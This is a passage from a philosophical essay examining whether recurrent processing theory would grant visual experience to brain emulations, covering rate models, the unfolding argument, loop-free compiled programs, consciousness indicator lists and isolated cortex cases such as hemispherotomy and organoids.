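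Lamme's theory has to deal with this problem because he thinks recurrent processing organises features into objects. *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness* similarly argues that any mechanism of awareness must be able to bind results from many specialised areas, because we experience the contents of awareness as related to one another. One proposed solution is synchrony, in which the neurons for red fire in step with those for the left, and the neurons for green with those for the right. If binding depends on the exact spikes of particular neurons, a rate model can't reproduce it. If slower, population-wide rhythms are enough, a rate model could have activity in the red and left populations rise and fall together, and activity in the green and right populations do so at other moments.

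Another proposal is that the brain marks the features of an object by raising the firing rates of the neurons that represent them. For example, neurons for red and left might rise to 26 spikes a second while those for green and right stay at 20. Figure-ground modulation fits this proposal, and so does the extra firing for the relevant curve in the experiments by van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema. A rate model can easily represent such differences.

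However, this method can mark only one object at a time if the colour neurons respond to their colour anywhere in the picture. Marking the second juggler too would raise all four populations to 26 and bring the ambiguity back. This fits poorly with Lamme's view that people see many objects at once, including ones they aren't attending to. The visual cortex can reduce the problem because many of its neurons respond to a feature only in a particular place. With separate populations for red on the left and red on the right, local loops could organise both coats at the same time without relying on synchrony. A rate model can do this too, but it needs far more than four populations.

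The evidence doesn't settle whether synchrony is necessary. The Cogitate experiment found no lasting synchrony, which counts somewhat against requiring it, but the experiment could have missed brief or very local synchrony. Kozuch mentions synchronised firing as one of three ways a representation might be stable. So neither his version of the theory nor Lamme's clearly excludes a model without spikes.

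Synaptic change gives a weaker reason to keep them. A rate model can follow a simple form of Hebb's rule:

Δw = η r_pre r_post

Here η sets the speed of learning, and r_pre and r_post are the rates of the sending and receiving populations. If feedback raises both rates from 20 to 26, the connection strengthens 1.69 times as fast. Many real synapses also respond to the order of spikes, strengthening if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakening if it fires just after. The rule above can't capture this effect, so an emulation that used it might learn the wrong things. But if an emulation with frozen synapses can have experiences, inaccurate learning shouldn't prevent an emulation from having them.

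Lamme also describes recurrence as interaction between neurons, which could matter on the causal-structure reading. When one variable stands for 1,000 neurons, all their effects on one another become a single connection from the variable to itself. Someone who thinks experience requires individual neurons to interact would reject such a model, even if its outputs were perfect. They would have to explain why neurons are the right units, rather than the molecules inside them or the small groups they form. A model with a separate rate for every neuron avoids most of this objection because it can keep each connection between neurons. On the algorithmic reading, either model could qualify if its feedback produced an organised percept.

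### How many neurons can share one number?

A rate for each neuron and a rate for each area are very different things, though modellers use much the same equation for both. Suppose V1 consists of 100 small groups of neurons, each covering one part of the painting. The juggler's coat occupies 10 of them. Once feedback arrives, these fire 26 spikes a second while the other 90 fire 20. The average for the whole of V1 is:

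(10 × 26 + 90 × 20)/100 = 20.6

If the juggler moves to the other side of the painting, the average is still 20.6. A slightly brighter wall with no juggler could produce the same average. A model that keeps only this average can have a loop between V1 and V4, but its V1 activity contains no information about whether there is a figure or where it is.

A model of average firing rates meets the simplest wording of the theory, but so would many trivial systems. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) observe that the necessary and sufficient conditions for recurrent processing theories haven't yet been worked out, and that every view of consciousness can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways. They also think it's unclear how strictly to apply requirements that researchers developed for humans. Because the theory is about seeing, it is reasonable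 to ask at least that the model's recurrent loops carry visual information.

This sets a rough limit on the size of a population. Its neurons should respond to the same small part of the visual field, so that a figure can cover some populations and not others. They should also prefer similar features, since averaging neurons that prefer vertical lines with neurons that prefer horizontal ones hides the difference between them. To reproduce the circuit that Kirchberger and colleagues found in mice, a model would also need to separate the pyramidal cells from the VIP and somatostatin cells. A coarse V1 with 100 locations, eight orientations and three cell types would need 2,400 rates. That is many more than the three populations in Klatzmann and colleagues' V1, but far fewer than the neurons in a real V1.

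Even 2,400 might be too few, because averaging neurons with the same preferred slant could erase the signal for a figure's interior. Zhao and colleagues found that signal in the pattern across many V1 neurons but not in their average response. The mixture of increases and decreases in Olsson and colleagues' scans of people suggests the same problem on a larger scale. The safest rate model would therefore give every neuron its own rate, or at least group neurons by how they respond to figures as well as by their place and preferred slant.

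A laboratory with a working spiking emulation could test whether its loops depend on spike timing, the remaining thing a rate model loses. It could randomly vary the delay of each spike by several milliseconds without changing the average delay, and adjust the inputs if necessary to keep every neuron's firing rate roughly constant. This would disrupt precise synchrony. If the emulation still separated the juggler from the wall, and masks still interrupted the late signal at the right times, a model with one rate per neuron could probably do the same. If the figure signal disappeared, replacing the spikes with rates would probably remove the organisation that even the algorithmic reading requires.

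## Would an emulation compiled into a loop-free program still be conscious?

On the causal-structure reading, an emulation rebuilt as a circuit with no physical loops would have no visual experience, even if it gave the same answers. On the algorithmic reading, it might keep its experiences if it still went through the same steps. But most programs that look loop-free aren't physically loop-free, because the computer running them reuses the same memory and processors.

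### Laying the loop out in a line

In the simplest version of the two-area loop, V1 receives 20 from the eyes and gets 0.3 of its own activity back from a higher area. A programmer can calculate V1's activity without a loop by giving every pass its own copy of V1:

first copy = 20

second copy = 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 26

third copy = 20 + 0.3 × 26 = 27.8

fourth copy = 20 + 0.3 × 27.8 = 28.34

The values approach 28.6, as they do in the loop. Programmers call this way of removing a loop unrolling. Each copy of V1 sends signals to its own copy of the higher area, which sends them on to the next copy of V1, so signals only travel forward. Each layer needs its own copy of the neurons and the feedback strength of 0.3, as well as the input from the eyes for its moment. The program still produces every value V1 went through, but in separate copies of V1, and no copy's activity comes back to affect it.

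The number of layers depends on how long the emulation runs. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, one second of looking at the painting of the fair needs about 50 copies of each area. A detailed model needs far more because its state changes at every time step. Unrolling one simulated second of Schmidt and colleagues' macaque model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take 10,000 copies, with 41 billion neurons and 242 trillion synapses in all. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds may require "supra-astronomical resources". Simply copying 86 billion neurons for each of 3,000 steps, or 300 milliseconds, would take about 260 trillion neurons, which is less than that phrase implies but still hopelessly impractical.

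Sometimes a chain of fixed length is enough. In the simple loop, an input's effect shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size with each pass, so the input from ten passes ago has almost no effect. A chain of ten copies could run all day and stay within a thousandth of a spike per second of the loop. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents version 3.0 of integrated information theory, describes a similar replacement that matches a strongly recurrent network over at least four time steps. The replacement stores each state by passing it down a chain with one node for every step. But a loop that settles into an attractor, as Kozuch's theory may require, can hold the effect of an event for as long as it runs, and an exact replacement would need a chain long enough to cover the whole run.

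A recurrent network can also run longer on a difficult picture, whereas a loop-free network has a fixed depth. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a recurrent network by Spoerer and colleagues that stopped once its confidence about what an image showed reached a set threshold. The experimenters could make this one network roughly match the accuracy of each of several feedforward networks, using the same average amount of computation, by changing the threshold.

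Instead of unrolling a loop, a compiler can replace it with a direct calculation of its final output. For a steady picture, V1 always settles at the input divided by 0.7, so multiplying the input once by about 1.43 gives the same result. Both methods are forms of unfolding because they give the loop's final output, but this shortcut leaves out all of V1's activity before it settles.

### The unfolding argument

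Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used the possibility of such replacements against what they call causal structure theories, which identify consciousness with a particular way in which a system's parts interact. They count both recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory among these. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which rest on people's reports of their experiences.
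2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't treat a kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

They conclude that causal structure theories face a dilemma. If a defender accepts that the feedforward system can be conscious, the theory is false. If the defender denies this, no experiment could show whether the denial is right, and the theory is outside science.

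The second premise rests on theorems showing that recurrent and feedforward networks can each approximate any input-output function arbitrarily closely. Doerig and colleagues extend the premise to experiments with electrodes and magnetic pulses by treating the current or pulse as another input.

They illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary operation. Surgeons replace the recurrent sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same spikes as the original tissue. The rest of the brain can't detect any difference, so the patient still says she enjoys the sound of the rain. None of her reports would support the claim that she no longer experiences sound. After the same operation on V1 and V4, a viewer would still praise the juggler's red coat.

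The argument also works in reverse, because engineers could add loops to a feedforward network and cancel their effect in later layers, making the network recurrent without changing what it does. Lamme has a reasonable answer if he thinks consciousness requires perceptual organisation, since the added loops don't organise anything.

Doerig and colleagues accept that recurrence may be a good marker of consciousness in people, and they attribute this link to the brain's limited size. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons to do the same job, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will use loops for its more complicated processing.

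Chandaria and colleagues exempt theories that identify consciousness with a function, such as global workspace theory. They sketch a loop-free workspace that copies information from each layer to the next, so that other processes can read it at any layer. Language models may already have something like this. Chandaria and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found that language models maintain a small set of representations that many later layers can read within a single forward pass.

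Lamme could claim the same exemption, since the theory's 2025 list of commitments allows for something other than loops to perform their function. If experience depends on organising features into a scene, a loop-free network that did this could be conscious, and the unfolding argument would not refute the theory. But recurrence would then be necessary for consciousness only in brains like ours, so the absence of loops in an emulation would not prove that it wasn't conscious.

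### Can evidence from inside the brain count?

Lamme rejects the fourth premise because he wants neural evidence to have the same standing as reports, and his objection has some force. Doerig and colleagues argue that figure-ground experiments can't support his theory, because a feedforward network could give the same reports as the people in them. But masking and magnetic stimulation can still provide evidence that human vision needs loops, just as a mechanic can show that a car runs on petrol even though an electric motor could turn the same wheels. Neither method can show that everything that sees needs loops. The unfolding argument therefore only slightly weakens the theory as an account of people, but it weakens the theory's application to emulations considerably more.

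Finding out whether a system contains loops is easier than finding out whether it is conscious. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that has exactly the same relation between input and output at the moment of response. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run. Recording from one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording from all four took about four trials. An emulation's builders could simply read the code. But the recordings reveal only the mechanism, and can't show that the recurrent network has an experience that the chain lacks.

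Another objection is that the argument would rule out too much. Many different procedures produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't identify the procedure any more than it can identify the wiring. For example, a program could add 7 to every input and immediately subtract it again without changing its outputs. If scientists can't study differences that don't affect behaviour, they also can't study whether a brain contains a global workspace.

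Defenders of the unfolding argument can reply that any system with the right outputs has a workspace in the functional sense. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that even a giant lookup table could then implement a workspace. She objects that nobody has a principled way to tell which input-output functions imply one. It's hard to see what behaviour could show that a table broadcasts information. The reply saves the argument by making "workspace" little more than a name for certain behaviour, which few supporters of the workspace theory would accept.

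Critics including Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues have appealed to first-person experience. A healthy adult knows from her own case that her reports of seeing are usually accurate, and she has reason to trust the reports of people with similar brains. Albantakis points out that neither reason for trusting reports applies to the substituted system. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answered that science relies on measurement, and scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They added that if causal structure could change experience without changing any report, experience would have no effect on what people say, and the reports that causal structure theories rely on would be worthless.

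Their first point is fair, but the second doesn't follow for recurrent processing theory. If Lamme is right, the loops that make up a person's experience also help to cause her reports, and interrupting them changes what she says. Something else causes the same words in the patient with the implant, but that doesn't show that experience plays no part in causing the first person's reports. The critics' appeal to similar brains is also a problem for anyone hoping to find consciousness in a computer, because even an emulation with all its loops intact differs from a human brain in many other ways.

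### Would the replacement really behave the same?

The psychologist Marius Usher disputed the second premise in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*. He argued that the equivalence may hold for fixed functions from input to output, but not for patterns over time or for a network's response to damage. The theorems also guarantee only an approximation.

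The worry about approximation has little force for a digital emulation, which already runs in discrete steps. Unrolling can reproduce a run of known length exactly, including its pattern over time. Kent and Wittmann object that the unfolding argument treats time as a series of separate moments, in which a system receives an input and later gives an output. If brains work continuously, that could distinguish a brain from its unrolled version, but it wouldn't distinguish a step-by-step emulation from its own unrolled version.

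The looped and unrolled networks respond differently to damage. If someone silences the higher area in the loop, V1 loses its feedback and stays at 20. If someone silences only the second copy of that area in the unrolled network, successive copies of V1 are active at 20, 26, 20, 26 and 27.8, so the feedback recovers by itself. To make the loss permanent, they would have to silence every later copy too. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* likewise notes that unfolded systems tend to diverge from the originals after an intervention, and can't repair their structure.

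Doerig and colleagues could build a new network that takes a "silence the higher area" signal as an input and responds as the loop would. The new network would again match the loop's behaviour, though not its vulnerability to physical damage. Usher's objection does show that the two networks differ in more than how they are drawn. But discovering this difference by damaging components means examining the system's internal workings, which the third premise allows. The dispute then returns to whether such evidence can bear on consciousness.

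*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a recent mathematical reply about learning, presents proofs that rapid plasticity in a recurrent network's connections breaks its equivalence with a static feedforward network. Suppose each pass round the loop strengthens the feedback by an amount that depends on V1's activity. A bright picture might raise it from 0.3 to 0.31 and a dim one to 0.305, so no fixed strength in the feedforward network's next layer would be right for both.

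However, the connection strength in a loop-free program doesn't have to be static. A programmer can treat it as another changing quantity, calculate it in each layer, and pass it to the next layer along with V1's activity. Each layer then multiplies two signals instead of multiplying one signal by a fixed number. This takes more components but no loops, and it works for any run of limited length. The replacement must grow with the length of the history it takes into account, and the proofs also cover complexity growth and limited resources. They therefore count against a fixed network meant to match a changing brain indefinitely, but they don't rule out a loop-free program that reproduces ten seconds of an emulation.

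The result also applies only to systems that change quickly enough. It doesn't cover an emulation with completely frozen synapses, though it might cover one with the brief synaptic changes that follow a burst of spikes. Even where the equivalence fails, the reason could be that the loop-free network learns badly, which wouldn't show that it has no visual experience.

### A circuit, a program and a lookup table

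People use "loop-free" for systems that work very differently. Kanai and Ma distinguish some of them using a tiny machine that stores two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. If both bits start at 0 and the machine receives a single 1, that 1 passes back and forth between them indefinitely.

An unrolled circuit has separate components for x and y at every step. Its outputs match the original machine's for as many steps as the circuit covers. Kanai and Ma distinguish the two systems by holding y at 0, which requires fixing one component in the original machine but a new component for every step in the circuit. They conclude that the systems have different causal organisations, but leave open whether the difference matters to consciousness. The difference is limited, because an experimenter who changes y at only one moment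 alters one component in either system, and the later effects are identical.

A lookup table stores the right output for every possible history of inputs, and it contains neither bit. For 100 steps, the unrolled circuit needs about 200 components, while the table needs around 10³⁰ entries, because each new step doubles the number of possible histories. The table can't be used to find out how changing y would affect x, because no part of it plays the role of y.

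| Version of the emulation | How it finds V1's activity | Size as the run gets longer | Algorithmic reading | Causal-structure reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free circuit | Calculates each step in a new component | Grows in proportion | May qualify if it keeps the original steps | No loop between the areas |
| Program that reuses memory | Replaces V1's old value with the new one | Stays the same | Has the required feedback | Depends on how the hardware works |
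| Lookup table | Retrieves a stored answer | Grows exponentially | Leaves out the steps | No loop between the areas |

An emulation compiled into a loop-free program usually belongs in the middle row. A programmer might replace an instruction to repeat a calculation four times with four copies of the calculation. The program's text no longer contains a loop, but each copy can still read V1's activity from one place in memory and write the new value back there. The computer may carry out almost the same operations as before.

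Giving every step its own variable doesn't settle the matter either. A compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, often stores several variables in the same place if the program no longer needs the earlier ones. A defender of the causal-structure reading who cares whether one lasting component represents V1 may therefore have to say that an emulation's experiences depend on how a compiler saved memory. This is consistent with the reading's emphasis on physical structure, but it is strange for experience to depend on memory storage when neither the sequence of values nor the outputs change.

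The algorithmic reading also has trouble with networks that are almost equivalent to a loop. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain that residual networks, a type of deep feedforward network, are formally equivalent to recurrent ones if certain connection strengths are the same in every layer. Suppose an unrolled emulation qualifies because these strengths are all 0.3. Changing the third layer's value to 0.31 would make the network no longer exactly equivalent to a loop, though it would do almost the same thing. Someone who calls the original network conscious would have to either accept small differences or explain why one this small could end an experience.

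### Does an ordinary computer contain the loop?

When an ordinary computer runs the two-area model, it reads V4's activity from memory, uses it to calculate V1's activity, stores the result, and later uses that result to calculate V4's new activity. If an engineer changes the stored number for V4, the number for V1 changes at the next step, and the effect eventually returns to V4. In that sense each affects the other. But no wire runs from V4 to V1, and the same processor carries out both calculations.

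Chandaria and colleagues doubt that this is enough on a causal-structure reading. Their indicator for physical recurrence requires "simultaneous reciprocal causal influence between physical components" rather than feedback that occurs in sequence. They think a conventional processor doesn't meet this requirement because it moves data through shared hardware on a schedule, even when its program has many mutual dependencies.

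"Simultaneous" can't be taken too strictly, because signals between V1 and V4 take time to travel in each direction. In a living brain, the two areas influence each other over the same period. Lamme's theory gives no clear reason to require that both remain active throughout that period, which would exclude a processor that updates them in turn.

Integrated information theory gives a firmer answer. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that digital computers might in principle do anything conscious people can do without having experiences much like theirs. Chandaria and colleagues describe a comparison by Findlay and colleagues (2024) between a recurrent network of four units and a 117-unit computer that simulated its output. The theory's measure of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole was 391.25 for the network and less than 6 for the computer.

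Lamme can't simply apply this result to his theory, which has no such measure and doesn't share integrated information theory's rule that only the level of description with the most integration can be conscious. Kanai and Ma reject the assumption that a computer's units must be its hardware elements. They allow that a group of elements, or some combination of their states, might be a real unit in the system's own organisation. A defender of recurrent processing theory could therefore accept a loop between the memory cells for V1 and those for V4, even if the individual transistors don't form one.

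Chandaria and colleagues suggest checking, at this coarser level, whether changing one part has widespread effects on the others and whether cutting important connections destroys the organisation of the whole. An emulation with strong feedback could meet both criteria. Suppose a laboratory runs V1 on one computer and V4 on another, connected by a cable. Blocking the signals from V4 to V1 would remove the feedback, much as cutting a nerve pathway would. If the laboratory later moved both areas to one computer, the cable would be gone but the computed numbers could stay the same. A strict causal-structure theorist might say that the emulation lost its experiences in the move.

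Some of these doubts don't apply to brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips. Chandaria and colleagues describe designs in which each artificial neuron sends a pulse to others only after it receives enough input, and the same components handle memory and processing. But many digital neuromorphic chips use a single circuit to update hundreds of neurons in turn. An emulation is therefore more likely to qualify on both the algorithmic and the causal-structure readings if its chip has separate two-way connections between neurons, though this wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks experience requires living cortex.

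### What the indicator lists test

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of features that might indicate consciousness in AI systems. Two of them come from recurrent processing theory (the list is reproduced in McClelland 2024, *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*). The first is that the parts of the system that process input use "algorithmic recurrence", and the second is that they produce organised, integrated representations of what they perceive. Albantakis notes that Butlin and colleagues had to interpret recurrence algorithmically to include the theory in a list based on computational functionalism.

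A good emulation of visual cortex that reuses its memory would organise the scene and repeatedly apply the same calculation to its own results, while a lookup table would do neither. The unrolled version is hard to judge because it organises the scene as well as the original does and applies the same calculation to its own results, but uses a new component each time. Chandaria and colleagues give two answers. When they introduce the theory, which they treat as computational, they write that purely feedforward networks would remain unconscious. Later they say that a computational reading should treat a recurrent system and a deep feedforward one that mimics it as equivalent, because both carry out the same algorithm.

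The second answer is better for a network that keeps every step of the loop, but it gives too much credit to the shortcut that multiplies the input by 1.43, which produces the same final output using a different algorithm.

Simulating a network can also produce a false positive for recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that a program simulating a feedforward network of biological neurons still contains loops, because each neuron's next state depends on its present one. If those loops counted as algorithmic recurrence, even an emulation of the feedforward sweep alone would have the first feature on the list. Anyone using the list should therefore look for feedback between neurons or areas, which the simulated sweep lacks.

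McClelland argues that passing such a test wouldn't settle whether a machine is conscious, because all the evidence behind the list comes from living organisms. The same problem makes it hard to choose between the algorithmic and causal-structure readings. In the brain, the neurons that carry out the repeated calculation also form the physical loop. A mask or a magnetic pulse that disrupts one disrupts the other, so the experiments that support Lamme's theory can't show whether the calculation or the loop produces the experience.

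## Could an emulation of visual cortex alone have experiences?

If a computer can contain the right kind of loops, recurrent processing theory seems to imply that an emulated visual cortex could have visual experiences on its own, with no frontal lobes, no body and no way to report anything. Lamme places experience at stage 3, where only visual areas need to exchange signals. But he accepts that loops can't be enough for experience everywhere, since the spinal cord has them too. Whether the emulation would have experiences therefore depends on what is required besides loops, which nobody has settled.

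### How much of a person does seeing require?

People can lose many of the things an emulated visual cortex would lack and still have experiences. Kozuch points to patients with prefrontal damage who kept visual experiences that rival theories predict they would lose, though Matthias Michel disputes this. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini collect cases in which the brain has lost contact with the senses or the muscles. Some people who go blind still have visual images and dreams. In the most severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can't move at all and lose much of their sensation. Some later recall having been vividly conscious while paralysed.

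All these people kept a brain stem, a thalamus and most of their cortex. Their cases suggest that each missing part is unnecessary for experience when the rest of the brain is present, but not that the visual cortex could have experiences if all those parts were missing at once.

Split-brain patients may have experiences they can't report. They say they don't see objects on their left, because only the right hemisphere receives the signals and it can't produce speech. Yet many can draw those objects with the left hand. Lamme (2006) asked whether we should believe them when they say they see nothing. If the right hemisphere does see, the patient's brain contains an experience that the speaking hemisphere has no access to. An emulation of visual cortex alone would be a more extreme case, because it could neither speak nor draw.

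In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues report, Dehaene raised a related difficulty for Lamme's theory. He argued that each sensory cortex could have its own feedback loops, so the theory seems to allow one brain to have separate experiences of sight and sound at the same time. Dehaene thinks a brain has only one central conscious state at any moment. Lamme does not draw this implication himself, but it is hard to avoid if local loops are sufficient for experience. It also makes experience in an isolated visual cortex less strange, since the visual loops would never have needed to join the others to produce it.

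### Arousal and the thalamus

In Kozuch's formulation of the theory, loops in visual cortex are sufficient for experience only "if certain background conditions obtain". He thinks these probably include activity in the brain stem, which helps to keep the cortex awake. An emulation of visual cortex alone would have no brain stem, so it might fail this condition even if it reproduced the loops accurately.

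Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which subcortical activity could be necessary for experience. It might only put the cortex into a suitable state, which something else could also do, just as either lightning or a dropped cigarette can start a forest fire. Or it might be part of the experience itself, in which case cortex alone could never be enough. They also suggest a mixture, in which the brain stem only makes the cortex excitable, but some parts of the thalamus belong to the basis of experience because they bind distant cortical areas together.

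If the brain stem only causes experience and is not part of its basis, a programmer can replace it by giving every neuron a steady extra input or by lowering the threshold at which neurons fire. Builders would also have to emulate parts of the thalamus if those belong to the basis of experience, particularly the pulvinar, which exchanges signals with many visual areas. That would be a modest addition to a model of the whole visual cortex, but "loops within visual cortex" would then not be quite the right description of what makes people see.

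### Two neurons in a loop

In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner published what they called the small network argument. Two neurons that send signals to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for experience, those two neurons have experiences. Very small networks can also produce other supposed marks of consciousness. For example, three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, and about seven can support a simple working memory.

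In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme observed that many theories seem to lead to a high degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have experiences. He pointed out that adding a third neuron to a recurrent pair is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence, so Dehaene's theory has the same problem. In 2025 he still thought his own theory needed "some adjustments" to specify the nature and extent of the recurrence. Mudrik and colleagues note that nobody has said how many neurons must take part, or whether the feedback must involve the whole visual system up to the inferotemporal cortex or a loop between V1 and its neighbour V2 is enough.

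One response is to accept that two neurons have a very simple experience. An emulated visual cortex would then easily qualify as having experiences, but so would many electronic devices, and the theory would be little help in deciding which of them deserve concern.

Requiring perceptual organisation, the most likely missing ingredient, would exclude fewer systems than one might hope. For example, a network could have four units that respond to dots at four places in a row, and three pair units that each receive signals from two neighbouring places. A pair unit becomes active only if both of its places contain a dot, and it then adds 6 to the activity of the two units below it. If dots appear in the first, second and fourth places, the units for those places start at 20. Feedback then raises the first two to 26, while the fourth stays at 20. These seven units have used a feedback loop to group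 two neighbouring dots and leave out a third, which is a simple form of perceptual organisation.

Kozuch's requirement that a representation be stable sets a rough minimum size for living circuits. Neurons are noisy, so a pattern held by only a few of them soon breaks up, whereas in a large population much of the noise averages out. The requirement sets no such minimum for a computer program, which doesn't have to contain any noise, so even two simulated units could hold a pattern indefinitely.

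Lamme could require a minimum number of neurons, or a minimum variety of features for the loops to organise. Any exact figure would be arbitrary, but heaps exist even though any exact minimum number of grains would be arbitrary too. A vague minimum would leave the status of many small networks undecided. The vagueness would matter much less for a faithful emulation of the whole visual cortex, which has as many neurons and represents as many features as the visual cortex of a sighted person. If the biological loops are large and rich enough, the emulated ones should be too, unless the minimum applies to the whole brain.

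The doubtful cases are the partial models that researchers can run now, which have far more than two neurons but can't represent a scene.

### Cortex that surgeons have cut off

Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of experience that sensory input doesn't shape and that the body can't express. They consider whether one might exist in a brain kept alive outside the head, a surgically disconnected hemisphere, or a cerebral organoid (a small structure, grown from stem cells, that resembles parts of a developing brain).

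The first possibility became less remote in 2019, when Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues restored circulation and some cellular functions in pigs' brains up to four hours after death. They found no organised electrical activity across the brain, but the solution they circulated contained substances that suppress neural activity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an isolated brain could be conscious if its neural activity were not suppressed.

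Disconnected hemispheres are closer to an emulation of part of the cortex. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for children with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The child remains conscious through the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the isolated cortex to find out whether it has experiences.

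Brain scans gave ambiguous results. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* that consciousness was reduced in the isolated hemisphere. A later study found that the hemisphere's networks of co-active regions were still largely present, and raised the possibility of an island of awareness. But such networks can also survive in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma.

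In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared scalp recordings of electrical activity from ten awake children before surgery and between about seven months and three years after it. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children. In the other three, it isolated only the temporal, parietal and occipital regions of one side, which include the visual cortex. Those three are probably the nearest human counterpart to a visual cortex running without frontal lobes.

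The main measure was how steeply the power of the recording falls as frequency rises. Over a range of frequencies, the power P at frequency f roughly follows:

P(f) = c × f^β

Here c is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. Doubling the frequency divides the power by four when β is −2 and by eight when β is −3, so slow waves make up a larger share of the power when β is more negative. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but much less so during the vivid dreams that ketamine can cause.

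After surgery, β became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children, reaching values typical of the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. The other side of the brain still looked awake. The three children with partial disconnections showed much the same pattern. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

Their explanation fits Lamme's theory quite well. During slow waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the complex recurrent exchanges that many researchers consider necessary for consciousness. But on Lamme's account, the interruptions may be too infrequent to rule out experience. A slow wave in these recordings lasts at least half a second, and Lamme's loops form within roughly a tenth of a second, so they might have time to form between silences.

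Reports from sleepers don't settle the question either. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep said they had experienced nothing on 22, 28 and 50 per cent of awakenings, and on many of the others they described a dream. The isolated cortex was also diseased, and its activity was already somewhat slow before the operation. Scalp electrodes could have missed a small region whose activity remained closer to that of wakefulness.

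Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex produced slow waves mainly because it had lost its inputs from the thalamus and brain stem. The healthy hemisphere kept those inputs and showed no significant slowing, even though surgery had cut its connections with the isolated tissue. An emulation's builders can supply a substitute for the inputs, which surgeons can't easily do, so the children's recordings don't show that an isolated visual cortex has to be unconscious.

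The size of the isolated tissue also affects this activity. Igor Timofeev and colleagues studied slabs of animal cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres became active only once every 10 to 33 seconds, while one of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow rhythm of about one cycle a second. An emulation of a small patch would presumably also be mostly silent unless its builders replaced the missing input.

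### Showing it pictures or leaving it idle

An emulation that receives pictures isn't strictly an island, because its input shapes its activity, but it is the better candidate for experience. If it also received realistic background input to keep its neurons excitable, feedback could separate the juggler from the wall much as it does in a person. If loops in visual cortex are sufficient for experience, and the brain stem and thalamus only help to start them, the emulation would see the juggler. The tissue in the children's heads could not have seen anything this way, since no signals from the eyes could reach it.

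The activity of an idle emulation would depend on its background input. Without any input, the neurons in a simple spiking model stay at their resting voltage and never fire, so on Lamme's theory the model would have no experiences. With weak input, the model might produce slow waves like those of the isolated cortex. With stronger input, its recurrent loops could stay active continuously even when it is shown no picture.

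This continuous activity might amount to something like dreaming. Neurons that respond to similar features tend to connect to each other, so random input could set off patterns resembling edges or surfaces. Human dreams probably also depend on memory and other functions outside the visual cortex, so an idle emulation might produce only fragments. It might also produce no organised patterns, like the macaque model running on noise.

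Researchers could investigate this more easily in an emulation than in tissue. Bayne and colleagues suggest decoding the contents of an island from its activity, as others have done with dreams, but they doubt that a decoder trained on ordinary brains would work on an unusual one. A laboratory could show an emulation thousands of pictures, train the decoder on the emulation's responses, then leave the emulation idle and look for the same patterns. A match would suggest what the emulation was seeing, if it was seeing anything.

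Bayne and colleagues also propose a test of whether an island is conscious. The perturbational complexity index measures how the cortex responds to a magnetic pulse. The score is high when the response spreads widely and is hard to compress because different areas react differently. The index has correctly identified people as conscious when they were dreaming or having experiences under ketamine. A programmer could disturb a few simulated neurons and calculate a similar score, but researchers set the threshold for consciousness using human brains, and several rival theories predict the same human results. A high score would show that the emulation responded like a conscious brain, as its builders intended, but not that it was conscious.

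### Neurons in a dish

Brain organoids have never been part of an animal. Some produce spikes and complex waves that resemble recordings from premature babies, but they have had no contact with a visible world. If experience requires a history of such contact, that would rule out organoids but not an emulation copied from an adult's visual cortex, because years of seeing shaped the connections it copies. A model with randomly chosen connections is more like an organoid because it has no such history.

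*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023) discusses DishBrain, a culture of human or mouse neurons on a chip. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simple version of the video game Pong, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Given feedback on its performance, the culture learned to keep the ball in play longer. Montoya and Montoya argue that recurrent processing theory gives no reason to think the culture is conscious, because it has no cortical layers or complex areas and therefore very limited recurrence. They think integrated information theory does allow it to be conscious.

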